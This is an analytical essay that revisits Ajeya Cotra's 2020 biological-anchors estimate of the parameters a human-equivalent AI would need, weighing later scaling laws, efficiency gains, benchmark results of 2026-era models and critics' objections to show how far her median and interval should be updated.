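The simplest way to reduce the number of parameters needed is to train on more text. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, about 50 times as many as GPT-3. Under the Chinchilla law, a model with 3.6 billion parameters trained on that many tokens would reach the same loss as GPT-3 with about the same training compute. The corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives 10 billion parameters and three times GPT-3's compute. Both models would be at least 17 times smaller than GPT-3.

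Most of that saving was possible only because GPT-3 was trained on so little text for its size. Even with unlimited text, a model that already has the compute-optimal balance of parameters and training data could be made only about 7 times smaller (on the corrected fit) or 10 times smaller (on the original one) without increasing its loss. Long before that point, the extra training costs more than the smaller model saves.

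Developers accept some of the extra cost because they pay for training once but pay to run the model every time someone uses it. Erdil thinks demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4 was much higher than companies had expected, which made small models trained on a lot of text cheaper overall. Both 2020 estimates left out this incentive. The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws both minimize training cost, so they give a larger model than a company with many users would want.

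The quality of the training text also affects how many parameters are needed, but this effect is harder to measure. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues surveyed published estimates and judged that better data selection had cut the necessary training compute by at most a factor of three, but they considered the figure too uncertain to include in their totals. If parameters and data grow in equal proportion as compute increases, a threefold saving in compute cuts the parameters needed by a factor of about 1.7.

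### Distillation

In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one, for example by training on text the larger model generated. Erdil thinks GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models. The companies have not published enough to show how many parameters distillation saved.

The public evidence is less favourable. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compared some open models with versions compressed by distillation or by pruning (removing parameters that seem to matter little). The compressed versions usually had less ability per parameter than the originals. Their developers may have given them too little further training, so this does not rule out larger gains at the leading companies.

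Distillation also complicates any comparison with a forecast. A 200-billion-parameter model distilled from a 2-trillion-parameter one shows that 200 billion parameters are enough to hold the ability, but someone still had to train the larger model first.

### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model consists largely of many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi's model card for K3 lists 896 experts, of which the model uses 16 per token. About 3.7% of K3's parameters are active for each token, compared with 4.9% for Mistral Large 4.

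A mixture-of-experts design lowers the number of active parameters needed for a given score but tends to raise the total. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a twofold reduction in training compute to it. Total size still matters for factual knowledge. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's sample, total size explained 67% of the variation in factual scores and active size explained 41%.

Cotra knew of such designs in 2020 and mentioned GShard, an early one from Google, but her conversion from computation to parameters assumed ordinary networks. She used 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, whereas Kimi K3 performs about 0.4 when reading five tokens a second. Keeping her 10^16 FLOP per subjective second but using K3's ratio would raise the median to nearly 3×10^16 parameters, a hundred times higher than hers. Counting only active parameters would give 10^15. The parameter count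 has become a poor measure of a model's computation, so forecasters now have to specify whether they are counting total or active parameters.

### Reinforcement learning and reasoning at run time

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems lets a model do more with the same number of parameters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that progress in pretraining alone was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in compute each year, and that improvements made after pretraining raised this to more than thirtyfold. These later improvements therefore added roughly another factor of three a year. This figure is rough because it converts very different improvements into a single unit, and it covers more than reinforcement learning.

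Reasoning models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which adds computation without adding parameters. This also gives developers a reason to keep models small, since a model that writes ten hidden tokens for every visible one has to produce tokens quickly and cheaply.

On problems that models solve with long reasoning, Cotra's estimate of the computation needed may be much more accurate than her estimate of the parameters. Kimi K3 performs about 2×10^11 FLOP per token, so at five tokens a second it uses 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, one ten-thousandth of her figure of 10^16 for a transformative model. It would reach her figure if it wrote nearly 10,000 tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer, and models do sometimes write thousands of tokens to produce a one-line answer.

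Extra reasoning helps little with facts a model never stored. Li tested 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning, and it raised the factual score by 2.3 points on average, equivalent to about 40% more parameters. Tools can help more. Kimi K3 scores 43.5% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 56.0% with them.

### Ability per parameter

Xiao and colleagues tried to measure the combined effect of all these changes. They trained a series of small reference models and fitted a curve relating size to benchmark scores. For any other model, they could then work out how large a reference model would have to be to get the same score. They called this the effective size, and defined:

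capability density = effective size ÷ actual size

A model with 2 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3. Across 29 open-weight models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the highest density at each date followed:

ln(highest density) = A × t + B

With t in days, A is about 0.007, so the density doubles every 3.3 months. Xiao and colleagues call this the densing law. In one of their examples, MiniCPM, a 2.4-billion-parameter model released in February 2024, matched or beat the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from four months earlier.

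Part of this gain comes from extra training data. Xiao and colleagues calculated every effective size as if the reference model had been trained on 1 trillion tokens. Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters is trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the Chinchilla law, a model trained on only 1 trillion tokens would need 81 billion parameters to match its loss, or 23 billion on the corrected fit. The smaller model would therefore have a density between about 3 and 10 without any improvement in design or data quality.

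The law also can't hold for long or for every ability. Over the six years since 2020, it would have cut Cotra's median from 3×10^14 parameters to about 80 million, fewer than the smallest GPT-3 model had. Xiao and colleagues studied only models released since 2023, and warned that the growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models.

Li found hardly any such gain for factual knowledge. If the densing law applied to his questions, models of a fixed size would have improved by 1.29 percentage points a month. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the actual improvement was 0.13 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li's explanation is that a model can learn a more compact method of reasoning but still has to store facts such as the year a particular museum opened. Previous research estimates that a model can store about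 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

His claim that this falsifies the densing law is too strong, because Xiao and colleagues mostly measured other abilities. His result is also consistent with some compression. At the top of his 95% confidence interval, 0.33 points a month, factual capacity per parameter would double about every 14 months.

The limit on how many facts a model can store probably matters less for human equivalence than it seems to. Nobody knows the research fields of thousands of obscure computer scientists, but a person can look one up when needed, and so can a model with a search tool. Most of the skills a model needs to do a job are of the kind that now requires fewer parameters.

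### Algorithmic progress and Cotra's 30%

Most research on better methods measures savings in training compute rather than parameters. Cotra's forecast needed an estimate of these savings because she expected the compute requirement to fall after 2020. She said she had spent the least time on this part of her model.

Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition. By 2019, developers needed about 44 times less compute than in 2012 to match AlexNet, a well-known early network. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, so each unit of compute became 68% more effective every year. Cotra thought progress towards a transformative model would be slower, because researchers could not work on it as directly as on a narrow benchmark. She therefore lowered her estimate of the yearly improvement to about 30%.

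According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her 30% was lower than the later figure of about 200% because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little left to improve, while progress at the frontier was much faster. Effective compute, which combines physical compute with better methods, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 implied by the rates in her model.

The 200% figure is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6 times a year. Ho and colleagues estimated 9 times a year among the models with the most efficient methods, with a range of 3 to 40. Their broader analysis gave a range from no progress to a factor of 50.

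Gundlach and colleagues give a reason for caution about all such figures. They tried to account for the gains between 2012 and 2023, which earlier research had put at a factor of 22,000, by removing improvements from small models one at a time. The changes they tested together accounted for less than a factor of ten. Much larger gains came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with transformers, the type used in GPT-3 and nearly all language models since. This advantage grew with scale. Transformers needed 8 times less compute than LSTMs to reach one level of loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to the compute used in 2023, the advantage was a factor of 352, out of the total factor of 3,360 that they could explain.

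Cotra's estimate already assumed networks like GPT-3, so that factor of 352 should not count as progress since her forecast. Removing it leaves a factor of about 9.5, including a factor of 3.7 from the switch from Kaplan's split of compute to Chinchilla's. Even if all of this had come in the three years after 2020, the gain would be about 110% a year, well above Cotra's 30% but well below 200%. The comparison is rough because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters and did not study improvements made after pretraining.

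To see what these rates could mean for Cotra's median, suppose that the parameter count falls as the square root of the compute requirement, as it does when parameters and data grow equally. Six years of progress would then give:

| Improvement per year | Compute saved over six years | Fewer parameters by | Cotra's median becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (Cotra) | 5 times | 2 times | 1.4×10^14 |
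| 2 times | 64 times | 8 times | 4×10^13 |
| 3 times (later data) | 730 times | 27 times | 1.1×10^13 |
| 6 times | 47,000 times | 220 times | 1.4×10^12 |
| 9 times (Ho and colleagues) | 530,000 times | 730 times | 4×10^11 |

The square root is a convenient assumption. Some improvements, such as mixture-of-experts designs, save compute but increase the total number of parameters. Using the rate from later data lowers the median to about the rumoured size of GPT-6 Astra, but other published rates would put it between one twenty-fifth of that size and four times that size.

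### Today's models and the 2020 median

Nobody has trained a model anywhere near 3×10^14 parameters. The best way to test the forecast is therefore to see what smaller models can do:

| Task | Model | Parameters | Cotra's median is larger by | Level of a competent person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the next token of web text | GPT-Neo | 125 million | 2.4 million times | Yes, it beat all 60 players |
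| Graduate-level science questions | Kimi K3 (93.5%) | 2.8 trillion | 110 times | Yes |
| Software tasks of about a week | GPT-6 Astra | 10 trillion, by rumour | 30 times | In part |
| Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index | Claude Fable 5.2 (41.3%) | Undisclosed (Li puts Fable 5 at 3.5 trillion) | Perhaps 90 times | No |
| Customer requests at a bank | Kimi K3 (33.4%) | 2.8 trillion | 110 times | Probably not |

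On tasks where models have reached the human level, they have used at most a few per cent of the parameters in Cotra's median estimate, and sometimes far fewer. This is most true of short questions with definite answers, which are also the tasks most like Finnveden's benchmarks. His revised figure of 2×10^12 parameters has held up better. It is about the size of the open models that now score near the maximum on exams, although those models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time.

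Results are more mixed on longer and less tidy work. In 2020, Cotra listed kinds of work that models with short horizons could probably do largely or entirely, including customer service, routine coding and the work of a personal assistant. Models have done at least as well at coding as she expected. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, Kimi K3 scores 88.3%. Customer service has proved harder, at least on the banking test in the table, where no model on Kimi's card scores higher than K3. On AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, scores range from 12.9% to 30.8%.

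Kimi ran many of these tests itself, with its model at the highest effort setting, and the card includes no human scores. But the contrast between results on exams and on office work is too large to be an artefact of the test conditions. It also appears in closed models from several companies, some of which may be much larger than K3.

These failures do not show that the remaining tasks need more parameters. On SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming tasks, GLM-5.2 scores 13%, GPT-5.5 scores 14%, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 40% and K3 scores 42%. Li estimates that GLM-5.2 has about 1 trillion parameters and that GPT-5.5 is the largest of the four. These estimates are too rough to be conclusive, but the scores follow release date more closely than estimated size. Better training seems to have improved performance on this kind of work more than extra parameters have.

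### What a forecast about 2020 methods can tell us

Cotra's defenders can reply that none of this contradicts her. She estimated how many parameters a transformative model would need if someone built it with 2020 methods, and she handled later progress separately. If a 2026 model does the same work with a hundredth of the parameters, methods have improved, but 3×10^14 could still have been right for 2020.

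This defence is correct, and it applies to Finnveden too, but it makes the median almost impossible to test. Training a model of the median size would take 150 times the compute of GPT-6 Astra under Finnveden's original law, and nearly 12,000 times at 20 tokens per parameter. No developer would use that much compute on methods six years out of date.

Running the model would be expensive too. Erdil estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters, a third of Cotra's median, could run on 2024 hardware for about $3,000 per million output tokens. A person typing one word a second would take about 208 hours to write that much, so matching that person's output would cost around $14 an hour. He expected models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters to outperform a 100-trillion-parameter model by reasoning for longer, and he gave a 60% chance that frontier models would grow by less than a factor of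 ten in the three years after the generation due in 2025. So far they have grown by much less than that.

The defence also makes the practical question depend mostly on a different forecast, that of the rate of progress. To estimate in 2020 how large a human-equivalent model would be in 2026, a forecaster had to combine the median with such a rate. With Cotra's 30% a year, the answer on the square-root assumption was about 1.4×10^14 parameters. With the rate from later data, it would have been 13 times smaller. A forecaster could not have determined which rate to use from the brain or from GPT-3's benchmark scores.

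## What the uncertainty bands imply and how far to update

Cotra's median estimate is 3×10^14 parameters, and her 80% interval runs from 3×10^11 to 10^18, a factor of more than three million. A second estimate, such as the one from benchmark curves, could shift the median, narrow the interval or do both. How far to update depends on how wrong the second estimate might be and whether it is likely to be wrong for the same reasons as Cotra's.

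### The interval in compute and years

The 80% interval spans 6.5 orders of magnitude. If the logarithm of the parameter count follows a normal distribution, that interval is 2.56 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is about 2.5 orders of magnitude. The interval is slightly lopsided, with 3.0 orders of magnitude below the median and 3.5 above it, but a normal distribution is close enough for rough calculations.

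The uncertainty grows when we convert parameters into training compute. In Cotra's formula, the number of training samples grows as P^0.8. The computation for each sample grows in proportion to P, because she assumed a fixed ratio of computation to parameters. For a fixed horizon length, this gives:

training FLOP ∝ P × P^0.8 = P^1.8

The interval for compute is therefore 1.8 × 6.5, or 11.7 orders of magnitude wide. The table uses a horizon of one second and shows how long effective compute would take to grow from GPT-3's level to each requirement:

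| Parameters | Training compute | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10^11 | 2.6×10^25 FLOP | 3 | 2 |
| 3×10^14 | 6.5×10^30 FLOP | 13 | 7 |
| 10^18 | 1.4×10^37 FLOP | 25 | 13 |

The slower rate follows from Cotra's assumptions, and the faster one comes from later data. Crossing the whole interval takes about 21 years at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one. The figures in the last row are probably too low, since no company could keep raising its spending so quickly for decades.

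The parameter count contributes more to the spread in compute than the horizon length, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. She gave short, medium and long horizons probabilities of 20%, 30% and 15%. If we spread each of these evenly over its category, the horizon has a standard deviation of about 2.4 orders of magnitude. For parameters the figure is 1.8 × 2.5, or about 4.6. The variances of independent quantities add, so the parameter count accounts for nearly 80% of the combined variance. A good second estimate of the parameter count would therefore have been very valuable.

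### Benchmark scores as a measurement

One way to use Finnveden's result is to treat it as a noisy measurement of the number Cotra was trying to estimate. Let μ be the logarithm of her median (14.5), σ her standard deviation (2.5), x the logarithm of the benchmark estimate and s the standard deviation of its error. If both errors follow bell curves and are independent, then:

w = σ² ÷ (σ² + s²)

new median = μ + w × (x − μ)

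new standard deviation = σ × s ÷ √(σ² + s²)

The median should move a fraction w of the distance to the benchmark estimate. Under Kaplan's law, the averaged curve reached 90% at about 10^13.8 parameters. With an error of one order of magnitude, w is 6.25 ÷ 7.25, or 0.86. The median then falls from 10^14.5 to 10^13.9 parameters, or about 8×10^13.

The table also includes a Chinchilla estimate of 10^12.15, which lies between the results of the published formula and the rule of thumb:

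| Benchmark estimate | Error in orders of magnitude | New median | New 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3×10^14 | 3×10^11 to 10^18 |
| 10^13.8 (Kaplan) | 1 | 8×10^13 | 5×10^12 to 1×10^15 |
| 10^13.8 (Kaplan) | 2.5 | 1.4×10^14 | 8×10^11 to 3×10^16 |
| 10^12.15 (Chinchilla) | 1 | 3×10^12 | 2×10^11 to 5×10^13 |
| 10^12.15 (Chinchilla) | 2.5 | 2×10^13 | 1×10^11 to 4×10^15 |

The result depends heavily on the assumed error. With an error of 1, the interval shrinks to 2.4 orders of magnitude, and the Chinchilla estimate lowers the median by a factor of about 100. With an error of 2.5, the median moves a little over half as far on a log scale, and the interval is still 4.5 orders of magnitude wide.

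An error of one order of magnitude is hard to defend. Changing the scaling law alone moved the estimate by 1.65 orders of magnitude on the same scores, and reading the curve at 99% instead of 90% would move it by nearly three. The error must also cover the possibilities that a near-perfect score is not human equivalence and that long tasks need more parameters than short ones. If we allow one order of magnitude each for the scaling law, the target score and the difference between short and long tasks, and one and a half for the gap between benchmarks and human ability, the combined error is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 2.25), or about 2.3 orders of magnitude.

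Those allowances are guesses, but smaller ones lead to implausible confidence. With an error of 1, the Chinchilla estimate gives only about a 1.5% chance that the requirement is above Cotra's original median. Backtests also suggest a large error. After just one order of magnitude of extrapolation, a typical six-point miss in a predicted score could change the parameter count by a factor of 4 to 14.

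In 2020, a reasonable reader could have lowered the median by about half and narrowed the interval by a couple of orders of magnitude. The same calculation with the later scaling law lowers the median to around 2×10^13 parameters.

### What the agreement was worth

Finnveden took the closeness of the two estimates as some evidence for Cotra's median, and a rough calculation suggests how much. If her median was right and the benchmark method has an error of one order of magnitude, the benchmark estimate had a 38% chance of landing within half an order of magnitude of her median. If the method had no connection with the true requirement and was equally likely to land anywhere in the interval, the chance was 1 in 6.5, or 15%. Agreement that close is about 2.5 times as likely in the first case, so it would raise a 50% probability for that case to about 71%.

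The 90% point was actually about 0.7 orders of magnitude below the median. Widening the window to match gives a factor of 2.4, which is a small change. The assumed error matters much more. If it is 2.5 orders of magnitude, the chance of landing within half an order of magnitude is 16% even if the median is right. That is almost the same as the chance of landing there by luck, so the agreement would be almost no evidence for the median. Even a perfectly accurate method could have supported the median by a factor of only 6.5.

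Finnveden's range for near-optimal performance was also wide, covering about a quarter of Cotra's interval. He knew her median and marked it on his graph, so this was not a blind test. There is no sign that he adjusted the curves to match, but a reader deciding what counts as "close to optimal" could easily choose the part of the graph where the two estimates agree.

Shared assumptions are a bigger problem, because if one is wrong, Cotra's and Finnveden's estimates can agree and both be wrong. Cotra and Finnveden both pictured a larger version of GPT-3, built with 2020 methods, and the comparison between their estimates depends on Cotra's assumptions about horizon length. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden wrote that he was unsure whether horizon length was even a coherent variable.

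We can adjust for this by treating the errors as correlated. Suppose each estimate has a standard deviation of 2.5 orders of magnitude and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The combined estimate then has an 80% interval 5.5 orders of magnitude wide, compared with 4.5 if the errors were independent, so the correlation removes more than half of the gain from having a second estimate.

Anyone who counted the earlier agreement as evidence for the median should count the later disagreement as evidence against it. The Chinchilla estimate is 2.35 orders of magnitude below the median. If the error is 1 order of magnitude, an estimate that far away is only a fifth as likely if the median is right as it is by chance. This factor of one fifth replaces the earlier factor of 2.5, because both come from the same benchmark scores. If the error is 2.5 orders of magnitude, the disagreement is fairly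 weak evidence against the median, and the agreement was hardly evidence for it.

### How new models cut the interval

New models provide separate evidence. If a model falls short of human equivalence, estimates at or below its parameter count become less likely, and if it succeeds, higher estimates do.

Cotra made one such adjustment herself. Under some of her hypotheses, there was a noticeable probability that a transformative model would require no more compute than companies could already afford in 2020. The most compute-intensive training run of 2019, AlphaStar's, had used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. She reasoned that if that amount, or a little more, were enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative model, or would at least be having a massive economic impact with something weaker. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10^23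 FLOP to about zero, left the probabilities above 10^27 FLOP unchanged, and made the adjustment steadily weaker in between.

This removed about 10% of the probability in her short-horizon distribution and less than 5% in most others. It removed the most, about 30%, from the lifetime anchor, which takes the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32, about 10^24 FLOP, and multiplies it by roughly 1,000.

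She adjusted the compute distributions but not the parameter distribution. At a horizon of one second, 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP correspond to 1.4×10^10 and 2.3×10^12 parameters, so by the same argument she should also have given less probability to the bottom of the parameter interval.

The argument depends on companies being good at recognizing what more compute would achieve, and in hindsight they were only moderately good at it. GPT-4's training compute, about 2×10^25 FLOP, is in the middle of the range to which Cotra assigned less probability. She was right that a model in this range would not be transformative, but GPT-4 was far more useful than one would have predicted from companies' spending in 2020.

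The same reasoning applies to Kimi K3, a later model that has 2.8 trillion parameters and has not transformed the economy. If this proved that 3×10^12 parameters are too few, it would remove the bottom 21% of the bell curve and raise the median to 1.5×10^15 parameters. K3's better methods strengthen this evidence, since a model of the same size built with 2020 methods would presumably be worse.

But a model can also fall short because of how its developers trained it. Assuming a 50% chance that K3 would have fallen short even if 3×10^12 parameters were enough, the median rises only to about 7×10^14.

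Horizon length is one possible reason for such a failure. GPT-6 Astra's training compute was 9.4×10^26 FLOP. If methods improved threefold a year, that is equivalent to about 7×10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. Under Cotra's formula, this is enough to train a model with nearly 9×10^13 parameters at a horizon of one second, but only 2.7×10^11 at a horizon of 8.8 hours. Astra is not transformative, which rules out a large part of the interval if short horizons are enough, but almost none of it if the horizon is a working day. The progress on week-long software tasks favours short horizons, so it is probably right to rule out some of the interval.

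Successes are harder to use because the bell curve is for 2020 methods, and a success in 2026 only limits how many parameters 2026 methods need. Astra, for example, is rumoured to have 10^13 parameters. If better methods have cut the parameters needed by a factor of 27, then for any task Astra could do as well as a competent person, the upper limit for 2020 methods is 2.7×10^14. That removes just over half the curve and leaves a median of about 6×10^12. Without the adjustment for better methods, the limit would be 10^13, which would remove the top 73% of the curve and lower the median to about 6×10^11.

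A failure despite better methods therefore counts fully against small models, while a success counts for less because methods have improved. A forecaster can apply both cuts only if they concern the same task. Astra's success at some kinds of programming can put an upper limit on the parameters needed for them, even if Astra is too small, or too poorly trained, to run a company.

### What the interval leaves out

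Cotra's parameter interval applies only to her three neural network hypotheses, which together had 65% of her probability. The genome anchor had 10%, the lifetime anchor 5% and the evolution anchor 10%. The lifetime and evolution anchors don't specify a number of parameters. The evolution anchor instead estimates the computation in all our ancestors' brains since the first neurons. It assumes the average ancestor was about as complex as a tiny worm, and multiplies 10^16 seconds by 10^25 FLOP per second to get 10^41 FLOP.

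Cotra assigned the last 10% to the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. She thought 25% would be defensible but could not see how anyone would justify 50%. She estimated that training AlphaStar took less computation than a second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the first animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like.

The neural network hypotheses put 80% × 65%, or 52%, of her total probability inside the parameter interval. The other hypotheses add some more, but she did not work out how much. Calling the interval an 80% interval for human-equivalent AI in general probably overstates her confidence.

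Other possible errors have no probability attached to them. Karnofsky accepted that Cotra's framework assumes compute is the only major obstacle and assumes a single giant training run, and he thought neither assumption was likely to be true. He expected many narrower systems to spread through the economy first, bringing in money, data and attention that would gradually make AI more general.

Training data and environments are a particular worry. In the comments on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky's response to Yudkowsky, one reader argued that GPT-3's developers were lucky because people had already written vast amounts of material for training next-word prediction, and that nobody knows what the equivalent would be for general human ability. Another replied that companies can buy data, since a company spending $10 billion on one training run could use a tenth of that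 to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years. Buying data is a better answer for tasks that experts can demonstrate or check than for work whose quality nobody can judge quickly.

Leaving a factor out of a model can change its forecast as much as getting an input wrong. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts that Tom Davidson revised Cotra's model in 2023 to allow for AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median date for human-level AI ten years earlier, from 2053 to 2043. John Crox later put updated figures for spending, hardware and algorithms into Davidson's version and got 2030, another thirteen years earlier.

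### Objections to the whole approach

Some critics think refining the interval is a waste of effort. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argued that a wide interval doesn't fix a bad method. We don't know how the brain uses its computation or how the first human-level AI will use its own, and he saw no reason to expect the two to be related. If they aren't, a range that combines several brain-based estimates will contain the truth only by coincidence.

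He compared the method to forecasting from energy use. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Karnofsky replied that he would be interested in a forecast based on power if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if systems had become insect-like at around the power an insect uses, and if there were no better measure. Computation meets those conditions fairly well. The reply is partly convincing, because researchers have measured the link between computation and performance. But they have measured it only for neural networks, and it doesn't show how much computation a network needs to become human-equivalent.

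Yudkowsky also argued that the median was more likely to be too high than too low, because knowledge accumulates and researchers tend to find ways of building a capable AI with fewer resources. Cotra allowed for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky expected researchers to switch to different approaches, not just run the same one more efficiently. His example was mixture-of-experts models, although he doubted that they would lead to much. Developers have since adopted them widely, and he was right about the direction of the error, at least for any forecast about the years after 2020.

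The most useful part of the dispute is about whether Cotra's calculation sets an upper bound. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, his opponents suggested that it sets at least a soft one, since a huge network trained in a known way would probably work and someone might first find a way that needed less compute. Yudkowsky answered that the huge network might not work at all. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, perhaps at the level of GPT-4. His opponents replied that he then couldn't also be sure the estimate was too high. He conceded that there was "some justice to that" and separated his view that the method tells us very little from his view that Cotra's dates were too late.

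Karnofsky thought that something close to the GPT design would probably work with enough compute and a few more decades of innovation. Progress since then supports his view, because models have improved well beyond GPT-4 without abandoning transformers or gradient descent. But developers also added reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so this progress is not a clean test of his view.

If we read Cotra's median as a soft upper bound, the later benchmark estimate fits it well, since 2×10^12 is below 3×10^14. Cotra partly shared this reading. She expected her probabilities to be too low in the long run, because someone might find an entirely different path, but too high in the first few years, because data, testing or regulation could cause delays. Overall, she treated them as a rough central estimate. A bound is also a weaker claim than a median, because it leaves open how far below 3×10^14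 the requirement is, and the forecast depends on that.

Karnofsky used the framework to set limits on reasonable forecasts. He put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036, and had trouble seeing how anyone could put the 2036 figure above 50%. Forecasts have since moved earlier, and Alexander wrote in 2026 that most estimates for human-level AI fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Karnofsky's case against very late dates still looks sound, but his limit on early ones was too strict.

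Nostalgebraist, a blogger, argued that Cotra's elaborate framework mostly repackaged one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper, and that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Alexander thought the first criticism was unfair, since every forecast has background assumptions and Cotra had still drawn useful conclusions from hers. But he agreed that she had misdirected her effort. A model with many parts can depend on one or two numbers, and the input Cotra had studied least turned out to be the most important.

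Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. In the earlier table, the median requirement at a horizon of one second comes within reach after 13 years at one growth rate and after seven at the other. Cotra also used a single ratio of computation to parameters. Allowing for uncertainty in that ratio raises the standard deviation of the parameter count from 2.5 to about 3. With a benchmark error of 2.5, the Chinchilla estimate then lowers the median to 1.3×10^13 instead of 2×10^13.

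The date forecasts were also overconfident. According to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 summary, Cotra's report gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. By 2026, it had become fairly common to forecast dates in the earliest tenth of her distribution.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* takes a milder view. It calls the report the most useful its author had seen, but notes that the distribution for compute spans more than 20 orders of magnitude and doubts that the arguments should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. This view fits the calculations above better than outright rejection, since an interval that wide leaves the compute requirement almost unknown.

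### Whether "I don't know" is better

Yudkowsky renewed his objection in December 2025. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argued that bad estimates, with Cotra's as the main example, had influenced how Open Philanthropy spent its money. In the discussion that followed, he wrote that saying "I don't know" is better than giving a lot of wrong numbers.

One defender argued that biological anchors are a flawed way of predicting AI timelines but better than all the others. The best evidence for this was a comparison with superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. Cotra's 2020 report predicted training runs costing $1 billion in 2025. In 2022, superforecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $300 million by 2050. The explicit model did far better than general forecasting skill, at least on spending.

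Informal judgement came closer to current forecasts than Cotra's estimate of the 2050s. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, described a 2017 exercise in which eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute each drew a curve for when human-level AI would arrive, without seeing the others' curves. Their median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. But eight people from one institute are a small and unusual sample, and they had no method that others could inspect or correct. Crox could replace the outdated inputs in Davidson's version of Cotra's model and get a new date, which is impossible with a hand-drawn curve.

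Someone who thinks the brain is irrelevant to the parameter count should replace Cotra's bell curve with a flat one, so that the forecast rests only on the benchmark estimate. With the Chinchilla estimate and an error of 2.5 orders of magnitude, the median is then 1.4×10^12 parameters and the 80% interval runs from about 9×10^8 to 2×10^15. Keeping Cotra's estimate raises the median about 15-fold, to 2×10^13, and raises the bottom of the interval to about 10^11.
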